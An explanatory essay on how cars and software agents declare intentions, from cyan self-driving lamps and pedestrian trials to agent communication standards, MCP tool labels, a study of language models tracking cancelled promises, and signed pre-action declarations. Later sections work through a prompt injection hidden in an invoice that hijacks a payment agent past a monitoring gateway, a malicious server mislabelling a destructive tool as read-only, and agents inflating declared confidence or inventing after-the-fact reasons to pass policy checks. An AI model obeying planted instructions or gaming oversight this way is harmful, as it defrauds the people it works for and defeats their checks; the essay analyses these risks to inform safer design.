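In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed national rules for cyan lamps that signal when a car is driving itself. A car could have four to eight lamps, which would switch on and off together and have to be off whenever an occupant is expected to watch the road. Potter stresses in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without the lamps would still be legal. NHTSA has not estimated any safety benefit and thinks it has too little information to make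 the lamps compulsory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). Comments on the proposal closed on 25 November.

China's industry ministry, by contrast, has reportedly told carmakers to stop fitting turquoise lamps, because the national standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red lights on the outside of a car. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) adds that road users had complained about lamps that were too bright or at eye level. The ministry has yet to decide what to do about the hundreds of thousands of cars that already have the lamps.

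Some of these lamps may also have been misleading. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith saw turquoise lamps in Chinese showrooms on cars that could only assist a driver. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, he argues that the colour becomes useless if even some cars show it when no automated system is driving. A police officer who sees someone asleep behind the wheel would no longer know whether that person should be awake.

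A United Nations road safety forum recommends that highly automated cars signal both their "status and intention" to other road users, Smith reports. But the UN regulation now in preparation covers only status. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from a group of vehicle lighting experts, would have blue-green lamps switch on automatically when the car drives itself, but these would not show a pedestrian whether the car is about to stop. A separate proposal to the same task force, also titled *ADS marker lamps* (2026), gives social acceptance, easier enforcement and clear passage for emergency vehicles as the reasons for the lamps.

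### When signals help people cross

Most experiments have tested intention signals. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) compared how people crossed in front of a manually driven car and an automated one. Without a display, participants found the automated car harder to understand than the manually driven one and hesitated more. A display improved their understanding and decisions. They found the car's intentions even easier to understand after the researchers explained the display.

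*How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* cites one study in which displays on driverless cars improved the resolution of conflicts with pedestrians by 38 per cent, and another in which people became more willing to cross before the car had fully stopped. But it also cites researchers who think displays are useful only where there are no traffic lights or marked crossings.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) describes the most detailed test, which took place in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. The researchers asked 60 people aged 18 to 35 to cross a virtual one-lane road 50 times each. Each time, an automated car came round a corner at 30 miles an hour. In two thirds of the ordinary trials it stopped 3 metres short of the participant, and in the rest it drove past. Most times it stopped, a white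 light band around the car pulsed to show that it was giving way.

For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others, one second after. Both groups felt safer and stepped into the road earlier when the light was on than when the car stopped without it. The group that saw the light before the car braked crossed earliest.

The timing matters because the early light announces an action before the car takes it, while the late light confirms what the car is already doing, which is closer to status-sharing.

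### When the signal is wrong

A driverless car has little reason to signal falsely that it will stop. If a pedestrian believes the signal and steps out, the car's best option is to stop, so the signal is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because a car that is going to drive on gains nothing by drawing someone into its path. The main dangers are therefore mistakes, such as software faults, and sudden changes of plan.

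Holländer and colleagues tested what pedestrians do after a car's display has been wrong. Eighteen people wearing virtual reality headsets each encountered an automated car 12 times, with a banknote in the middle of the virtual road to tempt them to cross. A green walking figure on the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth encounter.

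In all 207 trials with a correct display, participants did what it indicated. In the nine trials with a wrong display, everyone waited. Some stayed on the pavement because of the yellow hand, even though the car had stopped completely in front of them. Trust in the display fell sharply, then recovered on the next trial. Afterwards, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as they expected.

The study is too small to show that people notice a false "stopping" signal in time, or to rule out a serious danger. The wrong display alternated between the two symbols, so only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that kept going. Even if each had a 35 per cent chance of stepping out, there would be a 12 to 18 per cent chance that none of them did.

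In Leeds, Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested how pedestrians responded when a car's light wrongly signalled that it would give way. After 36 ordinary trials, 18 of them with a truthful light, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 miles an hour and reached the participant in about 2.8 seconds. Crossing the lane takes about 3 seconds at a normal walking pace, so even someone who set off at once would still have been in the road. Thirty-five per cent of participants were in the road when the car passed, and it hit some of them. Others stepped out, saw that the car wasn't slowing down and stepped back.

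The light seems to have caused this. When the car drove past without a light, participants almost never entered the road. The researchers left seven people out of their main analysis for often walking in front of cars that weren't stopping, but the results were much the same with them included.

Twelve more ordinary trials followed, then a second false signal. This time nobody in the early-light group was in the road when the car passed, while some of the late-light group still were. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the early light had given people time to learn to wait and see whether the car slowed down, while those used to the late light had less time to wait and so may not have learned to check.

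The 35 per cent figure probably does not apply directly to real streets. The researchers told participants beforehand what the light meant, and made it brighter after people in pilot tests failed to notice it. Real pedestrians might miss it. The simulator also had no sound, and nobody could get hurt. On the other hand, participants had seen only 18 truthful signals before the first false one, while someone who walks to work past automated cars could see thousands.

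*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* is more reassuring, because its participants also took the car's movements into account when signals failed. That fits the Leeds result, in which most people did not end up in front of the car. But a display that misleads even a minority could still be dangerous.

### A true signal meant for someone else

A signal can also mislead people when the car is working correctly. Suppose a car lights its band to show that it will stop for a woman at a crossing 40 metres ahead. A man standing closer to the car sees the light, assumes it is for him and steps out. Testing the software would reveal no fault, because the signal was true.

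Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a person who misread a signal in this way would see the same thing as a person shown their false signal. Their result is therefore also a warning about displays that work perfectly. They suggest teaching pedestrians that a signal may be for someone else, but the man in the example still couldn't tell whom it was for.

Roads with several lanes create a similar problem. A car in the near lane may stop and signal truthfully while another car approaches in the far lane. A pedestrian who thinks the signal covers both lanes could walk in front of the second car. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on multi-lane streets. Drivers and cyclists also see the signals, and *eHMI for All* (2026) tested displays on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists.

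One possible remedy is to link the displays, so that the near car also warns about the far one. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found signs that this reduces misreadings. But when the researchers projected a red pedestrian crossing onto the road to encourage caution, only half the participants understood it as a warning. The others found it contradictory, because a crossing means walk and red means stop.

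Linked displays also make the near car responsible for what it signals about another car's behaviour. If the far car lacks the equipment, the near car must either rely on its own sensors or leave the far lane out of its signal.

### Does the car's movement say enough?

Some researchers doubt that cars need these displays. Moore and colleagues argued in *The Case for Implicit External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that a car's movement already serves as a signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite that paper as one of several suggesting that pedestrians rely mainly on a car's speed and distance, and may need a display only when these are ambiguous.

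Braking is much better evidence than a lit lamp that a car will stop. A car that brakes loses time and cannot instantly get its speed back, while lighting a lamp has no such drawback. Braking is also harder to misunderstand, because a car that slows down does so for everyone in its path.

The Leeds results support this case on safety. Without the light, participants judged the car's movement well enough to stay out of its way almost every time. The light made some of them worse at this, although it also helped participants start crossing earlier and feel safer. The virtual car took between 4.5 and 6 seconds to stop, so a pedestrian could save only a few seconds by trusting the light.

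The evidence is less favourable on comfort and understanding. In the 2021 experiment, people hesitated more in front of an automated car without a display than in front of a manually driven one, so they seem to miss something when there is no driver to look at. Pedestrians also learn little from a car's movement when it is stationary or creeping forward. Someone in front of a parked car that might pull out has no braking to observe. A signal could help there, with less risk because the car is not moving fast.

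On an ordinary road, a car could instead brake earlier to make its intentions clearer. This would delay the passengers slightly, but a pedestrian would need no training to understand it.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Even a completely reliable car has a problem if people know it will always give way. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians may take advantage of automated cars and cross carelessly, because the cars will always avoid risk.

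Suppose a pedestrian scores 1 for crossing first, 0 for waiting and −100 for being hit. If p is the chance that the car fails to stop, stepping out scores (1 − p) − 100p on average. That average is above zero only if p is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A pedestrian who thinks that one human driver in 20 would fail to stop should therefore wait. If only one automated car in 1,000 would fail to stop, the pedestrian should step out every time. On a busy street, the car might then hardly move.

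A driverless car could display "I am not stopping", but a pedestrian who knows that the software will brake for anyone in the road has no reason to believe it. Status lamps could even encourage pedestrians to step out by showing them which cars are safe to step in front of. The American proposal would make the lamps optional, so a maker worried about this could leave them off.

The experiments barely test this argument. The Leeds researchers excluded seven participants, each of whom had walked in front of more than a third of the cars that did not stop. One did so 17 times out of 18. They may have been careless because a virtual car could not hurt them, and Millard-Ball expects people to act in roughly the same way around real cars that always brake. But the behaviour of seven people in a simulator is weak evidence of how people would behave on a street.

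Road trials of the Mercedes lamps are unlikely to settle the question either, because Drive Pilot works on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians. A better test would compare how often people step out in front of marked automated cars, unmarked automated cars and ordinary cars on the same city streets. It would need to run for months, because people can't take advantage of the cars until they have learned that the cars always stop.

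### A second or two to check

A pedestrian can only check a "stopping" signal against the car's movement. The figures from Leeds show how hard this is. In the gentler of the two stops, the car began to brake 43 metres away.

| Time since braking began | Distance if the car is braking | Distance if it is not | Speed if it is braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 43 m | 43 m | 30 mph |
| 1 s | 31 m | 30 m | 25 mph |
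| 2 s | 21 m | 16 m | 20 mph |
| 3 s | 13 m | 3 m | 15 mph |

After one second, a braking car is only about a metre further away than one that is not braking, and the difference is hard to see because the pedestrian views the car almost head-on. After two seconds the difference is much clearer, but a car that isn't braking is then only 1.2 seconds away. A pedestrian who waited on the pavement to check has lost two seconds, while one who stepped out when the light came on has little more than a second to get back.

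An early light is even harder for pedestrians to check, because they see no braking for the first second. A simple safeguard would be to connect the light to the brakes so that it could come on only once the car had begun to slow down. This would prevent the fault that the Leeds researchers simulated, but pedestrians would lose some of the time they gain from an early signal, and the car could still speed up again.

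More thorough checks have to come after the encounter. If the car records when its light was on and how fast it was going, its operator or a regulator can count how often it signalled a stop and then drove on. The pedestrian has no such record and may never meet the same car again. The log could also miss cases where someone stepped out because of a signal meant for another person, since it would show that the car stopped where it had planned to.

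## Languages in which software agents state their intentions

Software agents that place orders, book rooms or run factories may need to tell each other about almost any action, so designers have tried to create general languages for their requests and plans. One of the first was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a US defence research programme around 1990. It did not define exactly what each message meant, and research groups developed incompatible dialects. A later language, FIPA-ACL, gave every type of message a formal meaning.

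### What it means to agree

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents was an association of companies and universities. The standard issued by FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message. In one of its examples, agent i asks agent j to deliver a box, and j sends this reply:

| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | agree |
| Sender | j |
| Receiver | i |
| In reply to | order567 |
| Action | j delivers box017 to location (12, 19) |
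| Condition | order567 has low priority |

The standard treats "agree" as a special case of "inform", the message type for stating a fact. Here the fact is that j intends to deliver the box under the stated condition. The rule for informing agent j of a fact φ is written from the point of view of a sender i:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that the sender believes φ. The second means that the sender does not think the receiver already has a view on φ, whether firm or uncertain. The sender must also want the receiver to believe φ. An agent that repeats an agreed delivery time just to close a deal breaks the rule, because it thinks the other agent already knows the time.

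So j may send "agree" only if it believes that it intends to deliver the box, but the definition does not require j to deliver it. If j tries and fails, it can promptly correct i by sending a "failure" message with the reason. FIPA leaves the receiver to decide how far to trust the sender, and its standard does not cover agents that have a reason to be insincere.

### Why outsiders cannot check an intention

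Suppose agent i works for a shop, agent j works for a delivery company, and the box never arrives. Agent j broke the standard only if it did not intend to deliver the box when it sent the message. In 1998, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh each objected that an outsider cannot find out what an agent intended.

One obstacle is that companies rarely show their code to others. Even with the code, an outsider might not be able to tell whether a program has the intentions it states. As Wooldridge (1999) explains in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of this kind to a program. One delivery program might keep a list labelled "intentions", while another has only a queue of jobs. Both deliver boxes, but no agreed rule determines whether the second intends to. A program could also keep a list of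 intentions that the rest of its code ignores.

Programmers seem to have run into the same difficulty. JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java, offers FIPA's message types but does not implement their formal meanings, according to *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013). All nine contributors to the paper thought FIPA's definitions unsuitable for open systems, where agents with different owners interact, though they disagreed on much else.

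### A delivery order as a commitment

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the obligations they create. A social commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), means that one agent, the debtor, is committed to another, the creditor, to bring about the result if the condition comes true.

Suppose a bookshop's agent offers to deliver a book by 11:00 on Wednesday if the customer pays by noon on Monday. The offer creates this commitment:

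C(shop, customer, paid by Monday noon, delivered by Wednesday 11:00)

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) describes the life cycle of such a commitment. For the book, the life cycle is as follows.

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| The shop makes the offer | Created, but conditional on payment |
| Monday noon passes without payment | Expired, so the shop owes nothing |
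| The customer pays in time | Detached, so the shop now owes the delivery unconditionally |
| The book arrives by 11:00 on Wednesday | Discharged |
| The deadline passes and the book has not arrived | Violated |
| The shop cancels before the customer pays | Terminated without a violation |
| The shop cancels after the customer pays | Violated |
| The customer releases the shop | Terminated without a violation |

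Only the debtor can create or cancel a commitment, and only the creditor can release the debtor from it. In an example from Telang and colleagues, a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 does not commit the customer to buying one.

Telang and colleagues leave penalties to the organisation in which the agents deal, rather than including them in the commitment. An online marketplace, for example, can close the account of a buyer who does not pay. *Combining Practical and Dialectical Commitments* describes a similar order, in which Cisco commits to delivering goods after payment, and names a court as the body under which the commitment is made.

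Software can work out the state of a commitment from the messages alone. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant's quote creates the commitment, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five units to ship. If the merchant sends the quote at time 0 and the customer pays at time 7, the merchant must ship by time 12. Any program with a complete log of the messages can detect a violation without seeing the merchant's code. One commitment can also depend on what happens to another, so a designer could add a commitment to refund the customer if the merchant fails to ship.

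### What stays hidden until the deadline

On Tuesday evening, the record shows only that the customer has paid and the deadline has not passed, whether the book is in a van on its way to the customer or the shop never had a copy. A commitment is no easier to check in advance than a car's planned path, but it does set when the plan counts as broken and who is responsible.

The life cycle also gives the shop little reason to warn the customer early. If the shop discovers on Tuesday that it has no copy, it commits a violation whether it cancels then or says nothing until Wednesday, though the customer would much rather know on Tuesday. A marketplace could encourage early warnings by charging the shop less for a prompt cancellation than for a missed deadline.

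Even after the deadline, the two sides may disagree about what happened. If a courier delivers the book, the customer sees it arrive but the shop does not, so a dishonest customer could deny receiving it. Messages can also cross. If the customer pays at 11:59 on Monday just as the shop cancels, each agent may record its own side's message first. The cancellation is then a violation according to the customer's agent's record, but the shop owes nothing according to its own agent's record.

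In his part of a paper written with colleagues, Amit Chopra warns that real agents will often see different messages and draw conflicting conclusions about who owes what. He has designed rules for handling commitments that avoid such conflicts. Telang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents communicate synchronously, which rules out messages crossing in transit. On a real network, a shared log with time stamps could settle the order of events if both sides trusted whoever kept it.

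### The case for keeping beliefs and intentions

Wooldridge addressed his own objection by replacing belief with a definition of knowledge, taken from the theory of distributed computing, that applies to any program. Under this definition, a program knows something if it is true in every possible situation in which the program would be at the same point in its code with the same memory contents.

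Suppose a delivery program reaches the line of code that sends "I will deliver before 11:00". The message follows the rule if every possible run that reaches this line with the same memory leads to a delivery before 11:00, because the program then counts as knowing that it will deliver by that time. If even one such run ends late, the message breaks the rule, even if the box arrives on time.

This makes the meaning precise enough for a mathematical proof, but checking it requires the code. The rule is also so strict that a delivery van's software could never properly promise to arrive on time, because the van could always get stuck in traffic. The approach suits promises about things that a program fully controls. Wooldridge's language includes a message for promising not to do something until a condition is met. A database could use it to promise to leave a record unchanged. He presented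 the language as a proof of concept, not a proposed standard.

Other researchers agree that meanings should be public but think commitments alone are not enough. Jamal Bentahar, who co-wrote the paper with Chopra and colleagues, argues that agents still need beliefs and intentions to decide what to say. He adds that an agent can meet all its commitments while breaking rules it never committed to, as when a courier speeds to arrive on time.

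Frank Dignum objects in the same paper that commitments only replace one problem with another. The shop's commitment shows what it owes the customer, but not what it will do, unless some institution responds when it fails to deliver. Chopra replies that a commitment is meant as a basis for judging whether an agent complied, and that any punishment is a separate matter. The reply is fair as a point about language design, but it does not help a customer decide whether to pay. Without enforcement, the offer gives the customer little assurance, though a public record of broken commitments could still warn others.

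Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubt that every message should be understood as a commitment. Someone who says that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven has not promised anything. Declaring a plan is not necessarily a promise either. If a car committed itself to every path it broadcast, it would violate a commitment by braking for a child. Cars might then announce vaguer plans, or none. Separate messages for plans and promises would be better. FIPA's "agree" is closer to a report of a plan, while a social commitment is a promise.

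### What today's protocols declare

The two best-known protocols for agents built on language models largely avoid these questions. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its abilities. Another agent can then send it a task and receive reports on whether the task is in progress, needs more information, is complete or has failed.

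A delivery agent's card might show that it can arrange deliveries, and its status might show that it is working on one, but neither shows the customer which courier it will choose or when it will book it. An agent can put a plan in the text of a message, but A2A does not require a plan, define what a plan would commit the agent to, or compare it with what the agent later does.

Keeping the agents' inner workings private protects business secrets but rules out the kind of proof Wooldridge had in mind. Customers can then check an agent only by what they can observe, such as its messages and whether the parcel arrives.

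The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI assistants to outside tools such as databases and email. The program that provides a tool, called a server, can label the tool as read-only or as able to make destructive changes. If a tool has no labels, the assistant's software should assume it may be destructive.

In MCP, labels such as "read-only" are hints that the assistant's software should not trust unless it trusts the server. Suppose an assistant asks the user before running most tools but runs read-only ones automatically. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the assistant would run it without asking. The label is not self-signalling, because a malicious server benefits from having it believed whether or not it is true. Giving the tool an account that can read files but not change them is safer, because a false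 label then cannot lead to deleted files.

The labels come closer to a declared plan than an agent card does, because they describe the effects of an action before anyone takes it. But they cover every possible use of a tool, including uses the assistant never makes. The assistant reveals what it plans to do only when it requests a particular action, such as cancelling order 567. The software can show that request to the user or block it, but each request reveals only the next step.

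### Misunderstandings in ordinary language

Agents based on language models usually write to each other in ordinary sentences. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that this loses distinctions that the older languages could make. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, because asking the visitor and giving the reason for the question could be awkward. A formal language can have separate messages for "tell me if you know" and "find out", while an agent that reads an ordinary question has to guess which is meant.

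Dignum and Dignum suggest building a traditional agent with explicit goals that uses a language model for parts of the work and checks that the model's results are right. They do not test whether this would reduce misunderstandings.

### Can language models keep track of a promise?

Under Singh's rules, only the creditor can release an agent from a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow a similar rule, which also lets the creditor name someone else to decide. The researchers scripted 1,440 workplace chats in which an assistant promises something to one person, such as telling Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. Later, Alice or someone else cancels the request, and the researchers check whether the assistant still books the room when the agenda is ready.

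Some chats included a written policy that only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it. To count as correct, an assistant sometimes also had to tell Alice why it had dropped her request. The table gives the main results for the six models.

| Model | Acted after the requester cancelled (no policy) | Acted after the requester cancelled and a colleague revived the request (no policy) | Correct overall, no policy | Correct overall, with policy |
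|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 72% | 35% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 100% | 36% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 67% | 25% | 35% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% | 72% | 29% | 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 8% | 50% | 81% |

The smallest models often carried out a promise that Alice had cancelled. One replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booked the room a few messages later. The declared plan was false but apparently not a lie, because the model seems to have lost track of the cancellation.

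Two larger models made the opposite mistake. When a colleague with no authority cancelled Alice's request directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent, mostly without asking her. Some of these failures had other causes, since the models also dropped 31 and 17 per cent, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled. When given the written policy, both models usually checked with Alice first.

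The policy helped much less with models that lost track of cancellations, and gpt-6-luna carried out cancelled promises more often with the policy than without it. Reminding a model whom it had made the promise to did not help either, and made this error more common in three of the four models tested. Also telling the model that the promise had been cancelled made the error less common. A model apparently needs to know whether a commitment is still in force as well as the rule for ending it.

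Wei and colleagues then had the models keep their own ledger of promises. This stopped four of the five models tested from carrying out cancelled promises. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna was correct in 83 per cent of cases, up from 49 per cent with the policy alone.

The ledger improves the agent's memory, but it does not by itself make the agent accountable to Alice. The agent writes the entries, so it could record a promise wrongly or change the entry later. To use the ledger as evidence, Alice would need an unalterable copy made before the agent acted. Signed records are meant to provide this.

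### A shared record of intentions in a factory

A record can also reveal conflicts between agents that have never exchanged a message. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a shared store where factory agents register what they intend to do. A language model turns each agent's statement into a structured entry with a goal, a strategy, any requirements and the circumstances in which it applies. Ordinary software then compares the entry with every other active entry.

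In the demonstration, a production scheduler registers a batch that will use about 92 per cent of the plant's peak electrical load from 14:00 to 16:00. An energy manager then registers a limit of 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The software detects that the two periods overlap and that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points. It suggests delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its power use, and a person or the agent responsible decides whether to accept.

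The check is similar to comparing planned drone flights before take-off, but it compares electrical load instead of airspace. The store also lets agents update or withdraw their intentions. For example, if a customer cancels an order, the scheduler can withdraw the batch so that other agents stop planning around it.

The demonstration shows that the method can work, but does not measure how often the language model would misread a statement. It covers one conflict in a simple simulation, and the researchers recorded the model's output so that the result would be the same every time. If the model read 92 per cent as 29, the software would find no conflict. Markaj and colleagues plan to reduce this risk by asking the operator to confirm each entry.

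They also postpone verifying agents' identities and comparing registered intentions with what agents actually do. Without these checks, a scheduler could register a batch it had no plan to run, just as a drone operator can file a plan for a flight they don't intend to make. Other agents might then leave electrical capacity unused to make room for the batch.

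## Signed declarations made before an AI agent acts

Some designers want AI agents to declare each action beforehand in a log that the agents cannot alter. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that an AI agent submit a record of its goal, reasons and confidence before every step.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. One person wrote the draft, which is not an adopted standard and expires on 30 December 2026.

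### What the agent declares

Suppose a company's accounts agent receives invoice 4471, in which Northgate Paper asks for £4,200. The agent finds a matching purchase order and delivery note, and decides to pay. Its declaration would include these entries:

| Field | The agent's entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | accounts:invoice:pay | Must be the exact name of an action, with no wildcards |
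| Goal | Settle invoice 4471 for office paper | Up to 500 characters |
| Basis of reasoning | Rule-based: the invoice matches purchase order 882 and the delivery note | A type from a list, plus up to 1,000 characters |
| Confidence | 0.93 | From 0 to 1, by the agent's own estimate |
| Need for human judgement | None | None, recommended or required |
| Step number | 6 | Must be higher than at the previous step |

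The record also identifies the session, the invoice and the credential that allows the agent to pay invoices. The agent chooses one of six types for the basis of reasoning: following a rule, drawing an inference, obeying an instruction, trying to reduce uncertainty, moving a larger task to its next stage, or retrying something that failed. An agent that cites an instruction must identify the credential or session the instruction came from.

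### From declaration to payment

The agent cannot pay the invoice directly. It has to go through a gateway, which Sato calls the Governing Enforcement Component. The payment then goes through six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway its payment request and its declaration together. The gateway rejects any request without a declaration.
2. The gateway checks that the declaration is complete, that nobody has used its identifier before, and that it matches the agent's credential.
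3. The gateway signs the declaration and adds it to a log that the agent cannot write to.
4. The gateway compares the request with the company's policy. For example, the policy might allow payments below £5,000 if the agent's confidence is at least 0.8.
5. If the policy allows the payment, it goes ahead and the gateway records the result. If not, the gateway records the denial and tells the agent which entries would have to change. If the agent has marked human judgement as required, the payment waits for a person even when the policy allows it.
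6. After a payment, the gateway compares the declared action with the one it carried out, and records whether they match.

Sato claims that this order makes "ex-post fabrication of intent" structurally impossible. Suppose Northgate complains three weeks later that it never received the money. If the company asked the agent for its reasons only then, the agent could invent some to fit the complaint. The logged declaration is better evidence because the agent wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

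But the log only ensures that the agent records its reason before it pays, and the agent may have already decided to pay by then. A language model can decide on a payment, then write a plausible reason for it and submit both together.

The order also restrains the agent more than its owner. A company that runs the gateway and holds its signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again. The strictest version of Sato's design makes this harder by keeping the key in protected hardware. For the simplest version, he recommends sending records to an outside log.

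### The same invoice with a planted instruction

Now suppose a fraudster alters the invoice before it reaches the agent, adding a line in tiny white type that instructs any AI system to pay an account ending in 8830 and describe the payment as a routine settlement. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads in the hope that the agent will obey it. The agent obeys and now plans to send £4,200 to the fraudster.

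Every field of the agent's declaration can be the same as before. The requested action is still accounts:invoice:pay, the goal is still to settle invoice 4471, and the purchase order still matches. The gateway logs the declaration, the policy allows the payment, and the final comparison shows a match.

The comparison finds nothing wrong because it covers only the name of the action. The record has no required field for the payee or the amount. A company could add them in an optional field, but the comparison would not cover that field. A company could stop the fraud by checking the account number against a list of its suppliers' accounts, but this check would work just as well without a declaration.

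Sato accepts that the record is a declaration, not proof, and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. He argues that the record still creates accountability, because an agent that acts against its declaration leaves a visible inconsistency. But the gateway's comparison shows no inconsistency for the hijacked accounts agent. An auditor could find the wrong account number by comparing the log with the bank statement, but only after the money had gone.

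### Checking the action and checking the reason

The gateway's comparison is a narrow form of conformance monitoring. It would detect a case where the agent declared "pay" but the gateway carried out "cancel". Such mismatches should be rare in a working system, because Sato already requires the agent to use the same action name in its declaration and its request, so the comparison mainly tests the gateway's own software. It cannot detect anything the agent does outside the gateway, such as logging in to the bank's website with a stored password.

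A stronger check would also compare the payee, the amount and the date. This would catch an agent that declared a payment to Northgate and then paid someone else, but not one that declared the fraudster's account number and gave a good reason for using it.

Checking whether the agent acted for the reason it stated is much harder. An auditor can confirm that purchase order 882 exists and matches the invoice, but this doesn't show that the agent paid because of it. The hijacked agent cites a real purchase order, although it is paying because of the planted line.

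One way to test a reason is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes. The company could run a copy of the agent on the same invoice without the purchase order. If the copy still tries to pay, the order was probably not the reason for the payment. The company could also remove the white text and see whether the account number changes. Such tests take time, and the company has to guess which facts to change. Sato's draft does not include them. Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a model's visible reasoning produced its answer.

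It is also unclear how much a policy should depend on the agent's reasons. Sato argues that policies would be more precise if they considered purpose, because two agents can request the same action for different purposes. But the fields that his gateway must pass to the policy include the type of reasoning and the confidence, not the goal. By contrast, *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), another individual's draft, requires the software that carries out an action to decide from the agent's verified authority alone and ignore any explanation the agent offers. This is safer against the planted instruction, because the agent's explanation cannot affect the decision. A newer version of the draft adds points at which a person has to approve.

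### What the confidence warning detects

If the policy gives confident agents more freedom, an agent gains from declaring high confidence whether or not the declaration is true. Sato's main defence against overstated confidence is a warning based on at least ten declarations. The gateway divides the number of requests it denied or sent to a person by the number with a declared confidence of 0.8 or more, and issues the warning if the result is above 0.4.

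The table applies this calculation to four agents that each make ten requests.

| What happened | High-confidence requests | Denied or sent to a person | Ratio | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten payments were correct | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| All ten went to a fraudster | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| All ten were correct, but five waited for a manager | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Two confident requests succeeded, and the gateway denied one of eight cautious ones | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

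The warning measures how often the gateway stops an agent, not how often the agent is wrong. It could detect an agent that keeps making confident requests that the policy forbids for other reasons. But if an agent exaggerates its confidence and the policy allows the request, the gateway records no denial, so the exaggeration doesn't trigger the warning.

The draft also states the rule inconsistently. The log format defines the ratio as in the table, but the text of the rule inverts it. Under the inverted ratio, an agent with ten confident requests and one denial would score 10 and get a warning.

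Denials create a further problem, because the gateway has to tell the agent which entries would have led to approval. In Sato's example, the agent learns that its next attempt needs a confidence of 0.75 or above, so an agent refused at 0.7 could simply declare 0.8. Sato limits this by requiring an agent that retries to explain what has changed, eventually bringing in a person after repeated denials, and never letting high confidence be the only ground for giving an agent extra powers. He also writes that the guidance should not reveal the policy's thresholds, but his example reveals one.

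A better test would compare the agent's declared confidence with how its actions turned out. If an agent declared 0.95 confidence in each of 200 payments, about ten should turn out to be mistakes. If 40 do, the agent is overconfident, whether or not the policy allowed those payments. Sato refers to a companion draft with a score of this kind. To use one, the company would need someone to find out which payments were wrong, and some frauds are never discovered.

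### Limits that the user signs

A declaration by the user avoids some of these problems. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. Its main documents are mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed declarations, called mandates, in two ways. If the user is present, they see the exact purchase and approve it. If not, they approve in advance an "open" mandate that sets limits. The agent later fills in a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the company that provides the payment credentials then check the purchase against the limits, using ordinary code rather than a language model.

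The limits listed in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would suit the invoice, although the protocol is meant for shopping. An accounts manager could sign an open mandate with these three:

- The payee must be Northgate Paper.
- The amount must be at most £4,200.
- The payment must take place by 30 November.

If the planted line then leads the agent to name another payee, the payment provider compares that name with the mandate and refuses the payment, whatever the agent's reasons. The check depends on the provider linking Northgate's name to the right bank account.

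AP2's signed mandate works because the agent does not set the standard by which others judge it. Under Sato's design, a hijacked agent writes both the request and the declaration, so it can make them agree. Under AP2, the agent may draft the mandate, but it takes effect only when the user approves it on a screen that the language model does not control. The agent cannot then change it without invalidating the signature.

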